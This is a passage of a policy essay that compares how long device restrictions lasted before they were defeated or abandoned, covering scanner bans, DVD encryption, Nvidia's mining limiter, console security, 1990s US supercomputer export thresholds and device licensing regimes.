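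Under the new rules, anyone who altered even one scanner to receive cellular calls counted as its manufacturer. This extended a rule for factories to owners, who were difficult to police. The House Committee on Commerce had already complained that the FCC enforced an existing ban on making or modifying eavesdropping equipment only in cases of satellite cable piracy.

Digital phones offered better protection. The committee put the price of equipment for intercepting digital calls at $10,000 to $30,000, compared with $200 for an ordinary scanner. Switching to a digital phone protected a caller from nearly everyone with a cheap scanner, including the owners of scanners from before 1994, without anyone having to find or alter those scanners. Because the price gap could close, the committee wanted to ban cheap digital scanners before a market for them developed. The FCC's 1999 rules prohibited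 scanners that could turn digital cellular signals into speech, and CustomsMobile's *Scanning receivers and frequency converters used with scanning receivers* shows that the rule was still in force in May 2025.

### DVD copy protection

Film studios had an advantage that the FCC lacked, because a DVD player is useless without discs and the studios decided what went on them. In 1996 they adopted the Content Scramble System (CSS), which Matsushita and Toshiba had developed, and early the next year they began selling encrypted films that players needed secret keys to decrypt.

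*Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* (2000), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, describes the licensing system. Hundreds of manufacturers licensed the technology royalty-free, for an administrative fee of about $9,200 per product category. In return, they had to keep it secure and leave out any digital output that could help someone copy a film.

The studios also planned for leaks. Touretzky (2001), a computer scientist, explained in a court declaration that different player products had different keys. If one key became public, the studios could stop using it on new discs, and players with other keys would still work.

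In late September 1999 Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only by their online pseudonyms reverse-engineered a licensed player and worked out the encryption method, CSS. They wrote DeCSS, a program that decrypted films and saved them on a computer. CSS had gone unbroken for about two and a half years.

According to Touretzky, the decryption program DeCSS used the key of Xing's software player. The studios dropped that key from new films, so anyone relying on it, including Xing's lawful customers, could no longer play them. The change did not affect discs that people already owned or the encryption method, and other decryption programs soon appeared.

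CSS was weak because its secrets were in the products of hundreds of companies, and an attacker could pick whichever product was easiest to break. A hardware player kept its key in a chip, but a software player had to hide the key in a program on the customer's own computer, where a patient owner could look for it.

The courts could do little once the program was public. In January 2000 a federal judge ordered the hacker magazine *2600* to take DeCSS off its website. The magazine complied but kept linking to other sites that offered it, and by July it had nearly 500 links. The Berkman Center records that the judge then banned the links too, and that an appeals court upheld the decision. Those orders applied to one publisher, while hundreds of other sites claimed to have the program.

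The harm DeCSS did is less clear. The studios' expert decrypted a film in 20 to 45 minutes, with almost no loss of quality. Advertisements for decrypted films first appeared online in substantial numbers in late 1999, soon after DeCSS came out. But the studios conceded that they had no direct evidence that anyone had used DeCSS to decrypt a particular film and then sent that film over the internet. Large files and slow connections probably limited the harm at first.

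### Nvidia's limiter on mining

Some of Nvidia's customers could make money by removing the limit on its graphics cards. The cards are good at drawing video games, but they could also mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that then rewarded people for doing large amounts of computation. Miners were buying cards that Nvidia wanted gamers to have. In February 2021 the company released the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that slowed mining, and it later extended the limiter to most of the series. It also sold separate cards for miners (Harmer, 2022, *NVIDIA's RTX 30-Series Anti-Crypto Efforts Now Almost Totally Undermined*).

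Nvidia itself undid the first version of the limit by releasing a driver without it, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. A driver is the software that lets a computer use a graphics card. Nvidia then introduced an updated limiter. By August 2021, NiceHash, a mining software company, could recover 70% of a card's full mining speed. On May 7, 2022, NiceHash announced a program that recovered all of it on every limited model except two. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reports that NiceHash reached 90% on those two models within weeks.

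The limiter thus took 15 months to fail completely, but it had become much less effective long before. Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* explains that the program removed the limit automatically, so owners didn't have to open their cards or understand the discovery. It adds that NiceHash kept its method secret, presumably to make it harder for Nvidia to respond. Miners gave up little in exchange, since the later release worked with recent Nvidia drivers. But they had to trust whoever supplied the software. TechSpot's *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance* notes that an earlier "unlocker" had turned out to be malware.

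NiceHash also had a business reason to pay for the discovery. It was competing for miners and advertised higher earnings than they could get from any similar program. It could spread the cost over a great many users, whereas a gamer who wanted to mine occasionally would hardly have spent a year on the problem.

It is hard to tell whether the limiter helped gamers. Graphics card prices had been falling since at least the beginning of 2022, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022), but the limiter was only one possible cause. The full unlock came shortly before Ethereum was expected to switch to a system without mining, which would end miners' reason for removing the limit. Nvidia's limit therefore lasted almost as long as it needed to.

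### The Xbox One

Console makers usually sell the machine at a loss and earn the money back on games, so they have a strong interest in stopping pirated games, but they had a poor record of doing so. Chen (2019), a Microsoft engineer, said in the talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* that people had modified every earlier console to play pirated games.

Some of those failures were avoidable. *SoK* (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2024), a review of attacks on circuit boards, traces well-known attacks, including the chips that people add to consoles, to errors in design and implementation. The first Xbox, for example, hid its startup code but sent it to the processor unencrypted, so cheap custom equipment could read it on the way.

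Microsoft released the Xbox One in November 2013 with a much more careful design. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) summarizes Chen's account of it. The designers treated the owner as the attacker and trusted only the main processor, whose circuits were too small for anyone to alter economically. They assumed that an owner could read or replace anything else, including the hard drive and the memory. Their goal was to make an attack cost more than ten games, or about $600, rather than to make it impossible.

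When the console starts, a small security processor inside the main chip runs code that Microsoft fixed permanently at the factory. This code is a hardware root of trust, the part of a device that checks everything else and that no software can change. It checks the next program before letting it run, and the checks continue up to the operating system. Each cryptographic key is available only at the stage that needs it.

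Microsoft could replace every layer except the startup code. According to RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk, the keys changed between versions, so breaking one version did not let an attacker decrypt or run later updates and games. An attacker who wanted lasting access had to defeat the startup code.

Markus Gaasedelen, a security researcher, showed at that conference in early 2026 that he had done so, more than 12 years after the console went on sale. His attack disturbs the chip's power supply, and repeating it requires soldering parts to the console's circuit board. Kotaku's *The ‘Unhackable’ Xbox One Has Finally Been Hacked, 12 Years After Release* reports that it works only on the original model, and that the later Xbox One S and X were still secure. Microsoft apparently can't repair the original consoles with an update, because the startup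 code is permanent, which had also kept attackers from changing it.

The need for hardware work protects consoles better than it protects games. Gaasedelen's attack allows full decryption of games, so one altered console could supply copies to people who have done no hardware work themselves. Those people would still need something to play the copies on, and they may not want them, since most of the console's games are already available in better versions on PCs, according to Tyson in Tom's Hardware. Tyson also expects that someone could build an add-on chip to automate the attack, which would make each console easier to alter.

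Microsoft had also given some owners less reason to attack the Xbox One. Steil argued in *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* that the first Xbox used the same protection to block people who wanted to run Linux, people who wrote their own software and people who copied games, so all three groups worked on breaking it. From 2016, Xbox One owners could use a developer mode to install their own programs, including emulators for older consoles. Kotaku reports the view that this probably removed most of the motivation to break the protection. But the protection had also held for about two years before developer mode was available, which this view can't explain.

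### Why some limits lasted longer

| Limit | Start | Defeat | Time it held | Work on each device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cellular block in scanners | April 1994 | By February 1997 | Under 3 years | Small alteration |
| DVD copy protection | Early 1997 | September 1999 | About 2.5 years | None |
| Nvidia's mining limiter | February 2021 | Partial August 2021, full May 2022 | 15 months | None |
| Xbox One (original model) | November 2013 | Early 2026 | Over 12 years | Soldering |

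The Xbox One had nearly every feature in its favor, so the table can't show which mattered most. The PlayStation 4 is a closer comparison, since Sony launched it in the same year. Kotaku says people considered it broken by 2016, although Chen still counted it as secure in a 2019 talk. It sold twice as well as the Xbox One, so more people stood to gain from an attack, and altering it took no soldering. The Xbox One's better hardware security probably explains part of the difference, but the greater number of people who stood to gain from attacking the PlayStation 4 may explain some of it too.

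Updates help a maker only if owners want them. In September 2026, *PS5 Might Have A Real And Dangerous Jailbreak Coming Soon* (Parreno, 2026) advised PlayStation 5 owners to keep their consoles offline and refuse updates if they wanted to use an expected attack. Staying offline is a real loss for someone who plays with friends online, but almost none for someone who wants to play copied games alone. Owners of scanners and ordinary DVD players had no online service to lose.

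The attack that Parreno described also shows how makers try to keep discoveries private. The person who found the weaknesses reported them to HackerOne, which pays for such reports, but someone else had already reported them. With no payment coming, the finder said the attack would soon be public. By the end of the month, someone had published a PlayStation 5 attack that worked on almost every version of the console's software, according to TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026).

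Even then, most owners may do nothing. Barr (2026), in *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles*, writes that the vast majority of players lack the time or patience to alter a console. Their time is part of c, even when the program is free. Barr also thinks Sony gave players more reason to alter their consoles by announcing that it would stop making discs for new games by 2028.

Flaws in factory-fitted limits are getting easier to find. Mirchandani (2026), in *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do*, reports that OpenAI's coding tool Codex helped someone break the protection on Nintendo's newest console, although limitations remain. This will shorten the life of limits that survive only because nobody has found the flaw. It matters less for the original Xbox One, whose owners still have to open the case and solder.

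## American export limits on powerful computers in the 1990s

An export license limits who can buy a machine but doesn't change the machine. In the 1990s the US government required licenses for sales of the fastest computers to many countries, because foreign weapons programs could use them to design aircraft, break codes and simulate nuclear explosions. American companies dominated the world market, followed by a few Japanese ones, so a rule on a handful of firms could cover nearly every new machine.

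### A threshold that kept rising

The rule depended on a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials calculated this rating from the hardware alone, mainly from how many operations the processors could in theory perform each second and the length of the numbers they worked on. A personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II processor rated 408 MTOPS, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The auditors cautioned that a rating does not show how fast a computer will run a particular program.

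According to Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart's *Building on the Basics* (1995), the United States controlled nearly all computer exports to communist countries until the mid-1980s. In January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted controls on early personal computers such as the IBM PC-XT, because manufacturers around the world were selling millions of similar machines. Supercomputers were easier to control. The United States and Japan agreed in 1984 to regulate them jointly, and did so with a list of about ten models until 1991, when they replaced it with a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The threshold rose to 1,500 MTOPS in February 1994.

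In January 1996 the Clinton administration introduced different thresholds for four tiers of countries:

| Tier | Countries | License needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Japan, Canada and most of Western Europe | None |
| 2 | 106, including South Korea, South Africa and most of Latin America | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military users and 7,000 for civilian ones |
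| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria | For virtually any computer, with refusal likely |

Military users in tier 3 included anyone working on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or on missiles. The exporter had to work out whether a buyer was a military user.

The thresholds soon rose again. For civilian buyers in tier 3 they went up as follows, according to GAO and to McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress:

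| Announced | License needed above (MTOPS) | Multiple of the first threshold |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 1 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 2.9 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 12 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 27 |

The threshold doubled about every 16 months on average. The separate limit for military users also rose, to 6,500 and then 12,500, before the government dropped the distinction in 2000.

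The last figure in the table reportedly came from a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. Each processor rated 6,500 MTOPS by itself, and the server rated 190,000. The new threshold let American companies sell the server to China without a license. By 2004, most new desktop computers rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so a Chinese office worker might have had a computer that would have needed a license in 1996.

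### Which computers a government can control

The 1996 thresholds drew heavily on *Building on the Basics*, which Seymour Goodman and two co-authors wrote at Stanford University for the Departments of Commerce and Defense. They argued that a speed limit on exports made sense only if some important military problems required fast computers, some country of concern had the scientists and industry to use the answers, and the computers had features that made them practical to control.

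A workable threshold therefore had a floor and a ceiling. The floor was the speed of the fastest computers that could no longer be controlled, either because they were American machines already in wide circulation or because countries of concern could build them. The ceiling was the speed needed for the least demanding military use above that floor, since a higher threshold would have left computers fast enough for that use uncontrolled.

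The study put the floor in mid-1995 at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military research uses started at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of operational uses, such as battlefield surveillance, started at about 10,000. A threshold could still be set between the floor and these uses, but the study projected that the floor would reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. Unless new and more demanding uses appeared, few military uses would soon remain above the floor. Existing uses would not keep ahead of it, because better software tends to reduce the computing power that a given problem needs. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, engineers had designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at only 958 MTOPS.

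To decide where the floor was, the Stanford authors had to say what made a computer uncontrollable. GAO summarized their answer as six factors: performance, ease of upgrading, physical size, the number of units sold, the sales channel and the price of an entry-level system. (The study's own detailed list has age instead of performance.)

The lower a computer's price, the more people could buy it. Many university and corporate departments could afford one at about half a million dollars, and the market was larger still at $100,000 to $200,000. Smaller computers were also harder to detect, because they could run in an ordinary room and were easier to move, while the biggest machines needed liquid cooling and special power supplies.

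The sales channel determined whether anyone could follow a computer from the factory to its user. Digital Equipment Corporation sold its computers through a large network of resellers and dealers, and dealt directly only with big corporate accounts. Companies' estimates of how many units they could track before it became difficult ranged from about 200 to several thousand.

Upgrading created a different problem, because a buyer could get an entry-level version of some machines for a few hundred thousand dollars or less, then add processors until it matched a version costing more than a million. Owners of the Cray CS6400 could insert new processors while the computer was running. Manufacturers had relied on their service engineers to notice what customers were doing, but these machines could run for years without a visit. Cray and Silicon Graphics were confident they knew where nearly all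 their machines were, but could not know how many processors each contained.

Finally, computers changed hands as they aged. One manufacturer said that customers removed half of its systems within four years of installation. This turnover created a supply of used computers that the makers could no longer locate. The study assumed that a model became uncontrollable about two years after it first shipped, when a successor was coming out and a second-hand market was developing.

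#### The auditors' objections

GAO accepted that technical change was making control harder, but objected that the study had no data or analysis showing that any particular computer was uncontrollable. For example, the study said that the cost of preventing leakage had become intolerable, but didn't estimate it. Its range of 200 to several thousand units was too vague to settle the question. American companies exported 3,330 computers of at least 2,000 MTOPS in fiscal 1997, far above the low end of the range and possibly within the high end. Only 171 of those went to tier 3, fewer than even the most pessimistic company thought it could track. Under the study's reasoning, computers sold to Germany or Hong Kong could then be moved elsewhere, but nobody knew how many were.

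The study had taken about three months, and the authors admitted that errors probably remained. The government's use of it was harder to defend, because officials could not explain why they had set the threshold for military buyers in tier 3 at 2,000 MTOPS when, according to the study, anything below 4,000 MTOPS was already uncontrollable.

The auditors also complained that nobody had assessed what countries of concern would do with the computers. The Department of Energy did not finish a study of their use in nuclear weapons work until June 1998, more than two years after the change. It concluded that fast computers would help China most, especially under a ban on nuclear tests, because simulations could partly replace tests. But simulations depend on data from earlier tests, so a country without that data would gain much less. A country building its first simple bomb could manage with personal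 computers. The export limit was therefore useful mainly against established nuclear powers trying to improve their weapons.

#### Limited foreign supply

The Commerce Department defended the new thresholds by arguing that powerful computers were available worldwide. GAO tested part of this claim by looking for foreign manufacturers and found few. Its companion report of the same day, also called *Export Controls* (GAO, 1998), describes three Japanese companies that competed worldwide, two of which said they had sold nothing to tier 3. One German company had made a few such sales, and a British one had never sold outside the European Union. Japan, Germany and Britain all had their own export controls. American companies told the auditors that they had not lost any sales in tier 3 to foreign competitors.

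The main tier 3 countries could not build good substitutes either. American officials rated China's machines at about 2,500 MTOPS, although China had announced one of 13,000. India's were rated at about 2,000, and an American official said Russia had never built one faster than that. The Chinese and Indian machines relied on American technology.

Commerce replied that foreign supply was an outdated Cold War test, since the market was now global and many American machines were already in circulation. GAO showed that a buyer in China could not easily get an equivalent computer from a maker outside the controls, but Commerce was worried that the same buyer could get an American one through a third country. GAO could not rule this out, and German officials told its auditors that they did not enforce American restrictions on reselling such computers. The evidence favors GAO on whether buyers could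 find foreign substitutes, but neither side had good evidence about diversion through third countries.

Export controls can also lead a country to build its own substitute, as happened in India. In 1986 India's weather bureau installed an American Cray supercomputer, under safeguards that kept the country's scientists from using it. According to Goodman and colleagues, Indian engineers were frustrated by these conditions and by the price of foreign machines, so they set out to build their own from commercially available processors. Their Param 8600, introduced in 1992, combined up to 64 processors. More than 30 Param systems went into use in India and abroad, including in Russia.

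### Sales without licenses

Commerce approved 395 export licenses for powerful computers in fiscal 1995, before the 1996 change, and 42 in fiscal 1997. American companies' exports of these computers rose from 301 in 1995 to 3,330 in 1997, even though the later figure left out machines between 1,500 and 2,000 MTOPS that the earlier one had included. Almost 96% of exports over about two years needed no license. China received 77 computers between January 1996 and September 1997, all without a license.

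The government had thus left much of the screening to exporters, who knew less than it did about foreign weapons programs. In China, where many state companies had ties to the army, even careful exporters could struggle to tell civilian buyers from military ones. The exporters were bouncers in Kraakman's terms, but they had no reliable list of buyers to refuse.

GAO reports that 17 computers soon went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations of export law and was fined the maximum of $8.5 million, or $500,000 per violation. McLoughlin and Fergusson, who count 16 IBM computers, identify the laboratory as Arzamas-16, where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. The laboratory was well known, and its head of computational mathematics had worked with Goodman and Wolcott on *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman,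 Levin and colleagues, 1994), a paper on whether such machines could be controlled.

The United States demanded the computers back. After two years of negotiation, Russia agreed instead to move them from the laboratory to a new commercial computing center in the same town. The center opened in October 1999, by which time the laboratory could have been using the computers for years.

A Chinese case ended better for the US government. In 1997, a Hong Kong distributor for Sun Microsystems allegedly sold a computer, without a license, to an army weapons research institute in Changsha, and the computer was back in the United States by November. Hong Kong was in tier 2 and mainland China in tier 3, so distributors in Hong Kong could lawfully receive computers that some mainland buyers could not.

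Congress responded with a law that returned some of the screening to the government. From February 1998, a company had to notify Commerce before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and several agencies then had ten days to object. If any objected, the exporter needed a license. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), the agencies reviewed 938 proposed sales to supposedly civilian buyers in a little over a year and objected to 101, or about 11%. They eventually licensed 16 of these, refused 6, and returned the other 79 applications without a decision. Returning an application also blocked the sale, although some exporters then substituted a slower computer that needed no license.

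The 11% roughly indicates how often an exporter's own judgment had fallen short. It includes some sales to India that agencies blocked because of sanctions after India's nuclear tests in May 1998, which an exporter could not have foreseen. But nine of the objections concerned buyers who had already received powerful computers without a license.

### Checking where the computers went

The same law required Commerce to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS that American companies exported to tier 3 countries on or after November 18, 1997. The department called these visits post-shipment verifications. Its inspectors looked for the serial number and any sign of an upgrade, and asked who could use the computer remotely. They also considered whether security at the site seemed too strict for a commercial business.

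In the first year, exporters sent 390 computers that required a visit. GAO found that Commerce had checked 104 of them, or 27%. Of the 286 unchecked computers, 187 had gone to China, which did not allow such visits until June 1998. Even then, its agreement with the United States did not cover computers that had arrived earlier or that lacked a Chinese end-user certificate. Commerce thought it futile to request checks on those. Excluding the 187 unchecked computers in China, Commerce had checked about half of the total.

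All 104 completed visits had a favorable result. In another case, still open, inspectors found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user, so visits could uncover diversion. But the favorable results are weak evidence about the machines inspectors had not seen, because most of the missing checks were in China, the country that worried Congress most.

Inspectors had little chance of finding out how a buyer was using a computer. Scientists at the American weapons laboratories told GAO that this was easy to hide, and the officials who made the visits had no special training in computers. An expert could examine a computer's internal records, but this would be expensive and intrusive. Visits therefore had some chance of catching a buyer who moved the computer to a weapons laboratory, but very little chance of catching one who kept it at a university and ran weapons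 simulations on it. In the earlier inspection formula, d was reasonably high for a missing computer but close to zero for misuse, so more visits would have done little to detect misuse.

Some licenses had stricter conditions, which could require the user to accept short-notice inspections, reviews of the computer's logs, or remote electronic monitoring. Commerce officials told the auditors that they had made no short-notice visits, did no remote monitoring and no longer reviewed logs. They considered these checks the responsibility of the exporter, which would then be monitoring a customer it hoped to sell to again.

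The visits continued to lag, and by January 2002 Commerce had a backlog of about 700, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. Some of the computers awaiting a visit were no longer fast enough for the government to control. The Chinese authorities had also denied inspectors access to some advanced computers with potential military uses.

### Linking ordinary processors

A threshold for each machine works best when computing power is concentrated in a single machine. By the 1990s, users could link ordinary computers into a cluster that worked on one problem. Eighteen Pentium II computers, each rated at 408 MTOPS, had a combined rating of about 7,300 MTOPS, above the 1996 threshold for civilian buyers in China. But a buyer could import all eighteen without a license because each was far below even the 2,000 MTOPS threshold for military users.

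The other parts of a cluster were hardly any easier to control. The network equipment was a standard commercial product, and programmers used the Internet to give away the software that divided up the work. Goodman and colleagues concluded that most clusters were almost certainly uncontrollable.

They still refused to use clusters to set the floor for their threshold, because a combined rating can greatly overstate what a cluster can do. Suppose a calculation takes one computer 100 hours. If it divides into 20 independent parts, 20 computers can finish it in 5 hours. If they must also spend 10 hours exchanging intermediate results, the job takes 15 hours, and adding more computers can't bring it below 10. At the time, the networks that connected clusters were 10 to 100 times worse than a supercomputer's internal connections, in both how much data they carried and how quickly it arrived.

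The value of a cluster therefore depended on the problem. Clusters did well at analyzing images, where each computer could work alone for long periods, but badly at weather prediction, where the air in each region affects neighboring regions and the computers must constantly exchange data. Some studies had found that about 16 linked workstations could match more tightly integrated machines on a considerable number of problems. In 1995, clustering offered a way around the threshold for some problems, but many important military problems still ran much better on a controlled computer.

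The gap widened as networks and processors improved. In *Export Controls* (2000), Harold Johnson, a GAO official, told a Senate committee that an organization could build a very powerful system from computers and network parts that needed no license, although it would also need the right programs to solve a complex problem. He noted that companies could ship processors of up to 3,500 MTOPS directly to civilian buyers in China and Russia. The government also did not generally control the other main components of computers with four or eight processors.

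The administration then cited the availability of these parts as a reason to allow exports of complete computers as well. In July 1999 it told Congress that foreign countries could assemble fast machines from American processors. Most of the parts came from American companies, so the government was partly responding to a gap left by its own rules on components. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had made this point to GAO a year earlier.

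Johnson also found that the administration was setting thresholds by what manufacturers said they would soon mass-produce, without waiting to see whether the products sold. Manufacturers had an incentive to forecast optimistically. The computers still had military uses, and the administration acknowledged in 1999 that it would have wanted to control some of those it was releasing if they had not been so common. Engineers had designed the Joint Strike Fighter on computers of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS. By May 2000, even a military buyer in China could import computers that powerful without a license. The new civilian threshold of 20,000 MTOPS was just below the 21,000 that one American submarine design project had used.

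Regulators could do more about upgrades, because the buyer of a large computer often went back to the same supplier for parts. The Stanford team's 1998 follow-up proposed rating a computer by the highest performance it could reach, instead of its performance when it left the factory. Later licensing rules counted an upgrade together with the machine it was for. An exporter adding 140,000 MTOPS to a system of 69,000 had to apply for a license for 209,000, according to the *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses* from BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau. This worked when the exporter knew about the existing system, but it did not stop a user from quietly buying a few dozen ordinary computers from different shops.

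The follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, concluded that hardware controls were still viable but much weaker than before. It was becoming hard to find a military use that was extremely important, that a country of concern would probably pursue, and that still depended on computers a government could control.

By 2001, GAO, a Defense Department advisory board and a Washington think tank had all recommended abandoning MTOPS. President Clinton, in his last month in office, said he supported ending the controls on these computers and was keeping them only because the 1998 law required it. In 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing that law.

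One alternative was to control the fast connections that turn separate processors into a useful whole. This would have addressed the main weakness of clusters, but critics replied that other countries sold similar equipment cheaply. American companies told GAO that only some of the most advanced network technology was controllable, because it was proprietary and customers needed the maker's help to use it. (The United States later limited connection speed in its rules for AI chips, then dropped that test in October 2023 in favor of measures of each chip's performance, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.)

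In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, replaced MTOPS with a new measure of speed, adjusted peak performance. It counts only additions and multiplications of long numbers, which scientific simulations use, and expresses the result in weighted trillions of operations per second. Supporters of such a change had argued that a much higher threshold would make exports easier to manage by leaving only a few supercomputers to control. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, critics replied that machines that fast were so rare that everyone already knew who had them.

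## Registers and inspections of devices in use

The US Commerce Department fell behind when it had to visit a few hundred exported computers a year. Household devices number in the millions, and a government that wants to control them must first find out who has them. It can make owners apply for a license, make shops report their customers, or assume that every home has the device and write to those that haven't registered. Owners move, die and sell their devices, so officials have to keep correcting the list. They also have to find people who never registered and penalize enough of them to make registering worthwhile.

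### Citizens' band radio

The FCC opened the main citizens' band service in 1958 for short-range business and necessary personal messages. Each user's license came with a call sign to announce on the air. An official who heard someone breaking the rules could look up the call sign and write to its holder. In the early 1960s, Time reported more than 350,000 licensed users and 10,000 new applications a month.

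Citizens band (CB) radio boomed in the mid-1970s, when truckers used it to warn each other about police radar and the general public joined in. Licenses rose from 1.1 million to 1.5 million in the first half of 1975, according to GAO's *Actions Taken or Needed To Curb Widespread Abuse of the Citizens Band* (1975). A license could cover several radios, and the FCC estimated almost 6 million authorized transmitters. An examiner spent about two minutes on each application. In *C B Radio* (1976), FCC commissioner Quello put applications at about 600,000 a month and legal users at some 12 million. At two minutes each, that many applications would keep about 125 examiners busy full time. The FCC resorted to a temporary permit, reproduced in *1976 Temporary CB License* (2016), that let people transmit while they waited for a license.

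A license was cheap and easy to get. In 1975 the FCC cut the fee for a five-year license from $20 to $4, and applicants didn't have to show that they needed a radio. But the rules prohibited hobby conversation, which was what many new owners wanted the radio for, and limited exchanges to five minutes. Giving a call sign while chatting provided the FCC with evidence of a violation, so many people used nicknames such as Bootlegger and Mule Skinner instead. Failure to identify the station made up a quarter of the 9,600 violations that the FCC cited in fiscal 1974.

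Nobody knew how many people had no license. The FCC thought that about a third of serious violators were unlicensed, while other estimates ranged from 50% to 80% of all violators. When its inspectors checked trucks with radios, nearly 57% of the operators had no license. These figures probably overstate the problem among ordinary users, because they describe truckers and people who were already breaking other rules. In a forum post in *Licenses*, trentbob recalls a later FCC estimate that only 10% of operators had no license, but this recollection is weak evidence.

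A radio can be detected whenever it transmits, but the signal doesn't include the owner's address. The FCC planned 13 traveling teams with direction-finding equipment and had money for four. Each team spent several evenings in a city, and GAO's auditors saw teams take as long as an hour to locate one violator. At that rate, four teams working four hours a night for 250 nights would find 4,000 violators a year, among almost 6 million transmitters. GAO concluded that the visits had not permanently reduced violations.

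The penalties favored people who stayed off the register. The FCC could fine only licensed users. It normally sent unlicensed users a warning letter, because it thought criminal prosecution too severe for most of them. A license therefore made its holder easier to find and to punish. Even licensed users faced little risk. The FCC issued 1,159 fines in fiscal 1974, roughly one for every thousand licenses, and usually reduced them from $100 to $25. Over three years it collected $105,902 of the $488,000 it had assessed.

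One proposed remedy was to require makers to build in, at the factory, a circuit that identified the radio automatically whenever someone transmitted. The FCC told GAO that it would take six to eight years for most transmitters to have the circuit, and that the agency would still have to register each owner and record every resale. It also expected some owners to alter their sets.

Meanwhile the service was getting worse for the businesses it was meant for. In a GAO survey of business users whose licenses were about to expire, 80% of those who gave reasons for not renewing blamed channels crowded with chitchat. In 1975 the FCC took chitchat off its list of prohibited uses, and in 1983 it ended individual licenses altogether. *Citizens Band (CB) Radio*, an encyclopedia entry, counts 20 million enthusiasts in 1977 but says the fad was over by the time licensing ended, so the flood of applications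 can't fully explain why the FCC ended it. By then the register took work to maintain and had never done much to control how people used their radios.

### The British television license

British households need a license to watch television as it is broadcast, and the fee pays for most of the BBC's work. The BBC collects it through contractors operating as TV Licensing. In 2000–01 a color license cost £104 a year, far more than an American paid for a citizens' band license, yet officials estimated that only about one in twenty of the homes and businesses that needed a license evaded the fee.

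#### Addresses and sellers

The British register lists homes instead of television sets. *The BBC* (2002), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, describes a database built from the post office's list of delivery addresses. Contractors updated the list every month and matched it against licenses in force. About 97% of households had a television, so the lack of a license at an occupied address was enough to raise suspicion. TV Licensing still writes to every address with no license on record, unless the occupants have declared that they don't need one.

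Keeping the list accurate took constant work. In 2000–01 officers visited 70,000 addresses that did not exist. Landlords were also splitting houses into flats, each of which needed its own license, while the post office still listed a single address. Auditors accompanied one officer in London who found two such buildings in about 40 visits. A project to replace the database failed, and the contractor paid the BBC £20 million in compensation.

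Renewals were easier because households that paid by direct debit, an automatic bank payment, stayed on the register without doing anything. By 2001, 49% of license holders paid this way, up from 15% in 1991, and only 2% canceled.

Shops were a second source of names. Under the *Wireless Telegraphy Act 1967*, anyone who sold or rented out a television had to report the customer, and TV Licensing's *As online TV takes off* gives the deadline as 28 days. Many shops did not comply. A market research firm counted about 10.6 million sales of television equipment in 2000–01, but the BBC's contractor received 6.7 million reports. Those reports led directly to 127,000 license sales, and the auditors estimated that full reporting would have added up to 74,000 more. The two figures together equal less than 1% of the 23.4 million licenses issued that year.

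Parliament repealed shops' duty to report television sales in 2013. Gone Digital's *Buying a TV in the UK?* (2013) dates the repeal to June 25 and describes it as part of a drive to cut burdens on business. By then the reports missed some of the devices people watched on, because shops never had to report sales of phones or of laptops without a television card.

#### Visits and detector vans

Officers visited addresses 3.2 million times in 2000–01. Nobody answered the door on 57% of the visits, and another 20% were to buildings that were empty or under construction. Officers still caught 398,000 suspected evaders, and the visits led to 632,000 license sales, five times as many as the shops' reports did. Courts convicted 128,894 people, who paid an average of £141 in fines and costs.

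These penalties were too small to explain why people paid. Officials estimated that 1.25 million premises were unlicensed, so roughly one in ten led to a conviction. By the earlier inspection calculation, the expected penalty was about £14.50, while a license cost £104. A household that cared only about money should usually have waited for an inspector to visit, though it might then have bought a license and lost some of the savings. Most households paid anyway, perhaps from habit or a sense of duty, or because they greatly overestimated their chance of being caught.

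The BBC encouraged that belief with an advertising campaign in 2000 called "Seeds of Doubt" and with vans that it said could detect a television in use. An older television can be detected because it leaks radio signals from its circuits. More recent equipment can use light. *TV detector vans*, a post on the LessWrong forum, describes a 2013 search warrant application based on evidence from what was essentially a camera. A court granted the warrant, and officers found a television. Auditors quoted by ISPreview also watched BBC staff detect viewing on devices other than televisions in controlled conditions.

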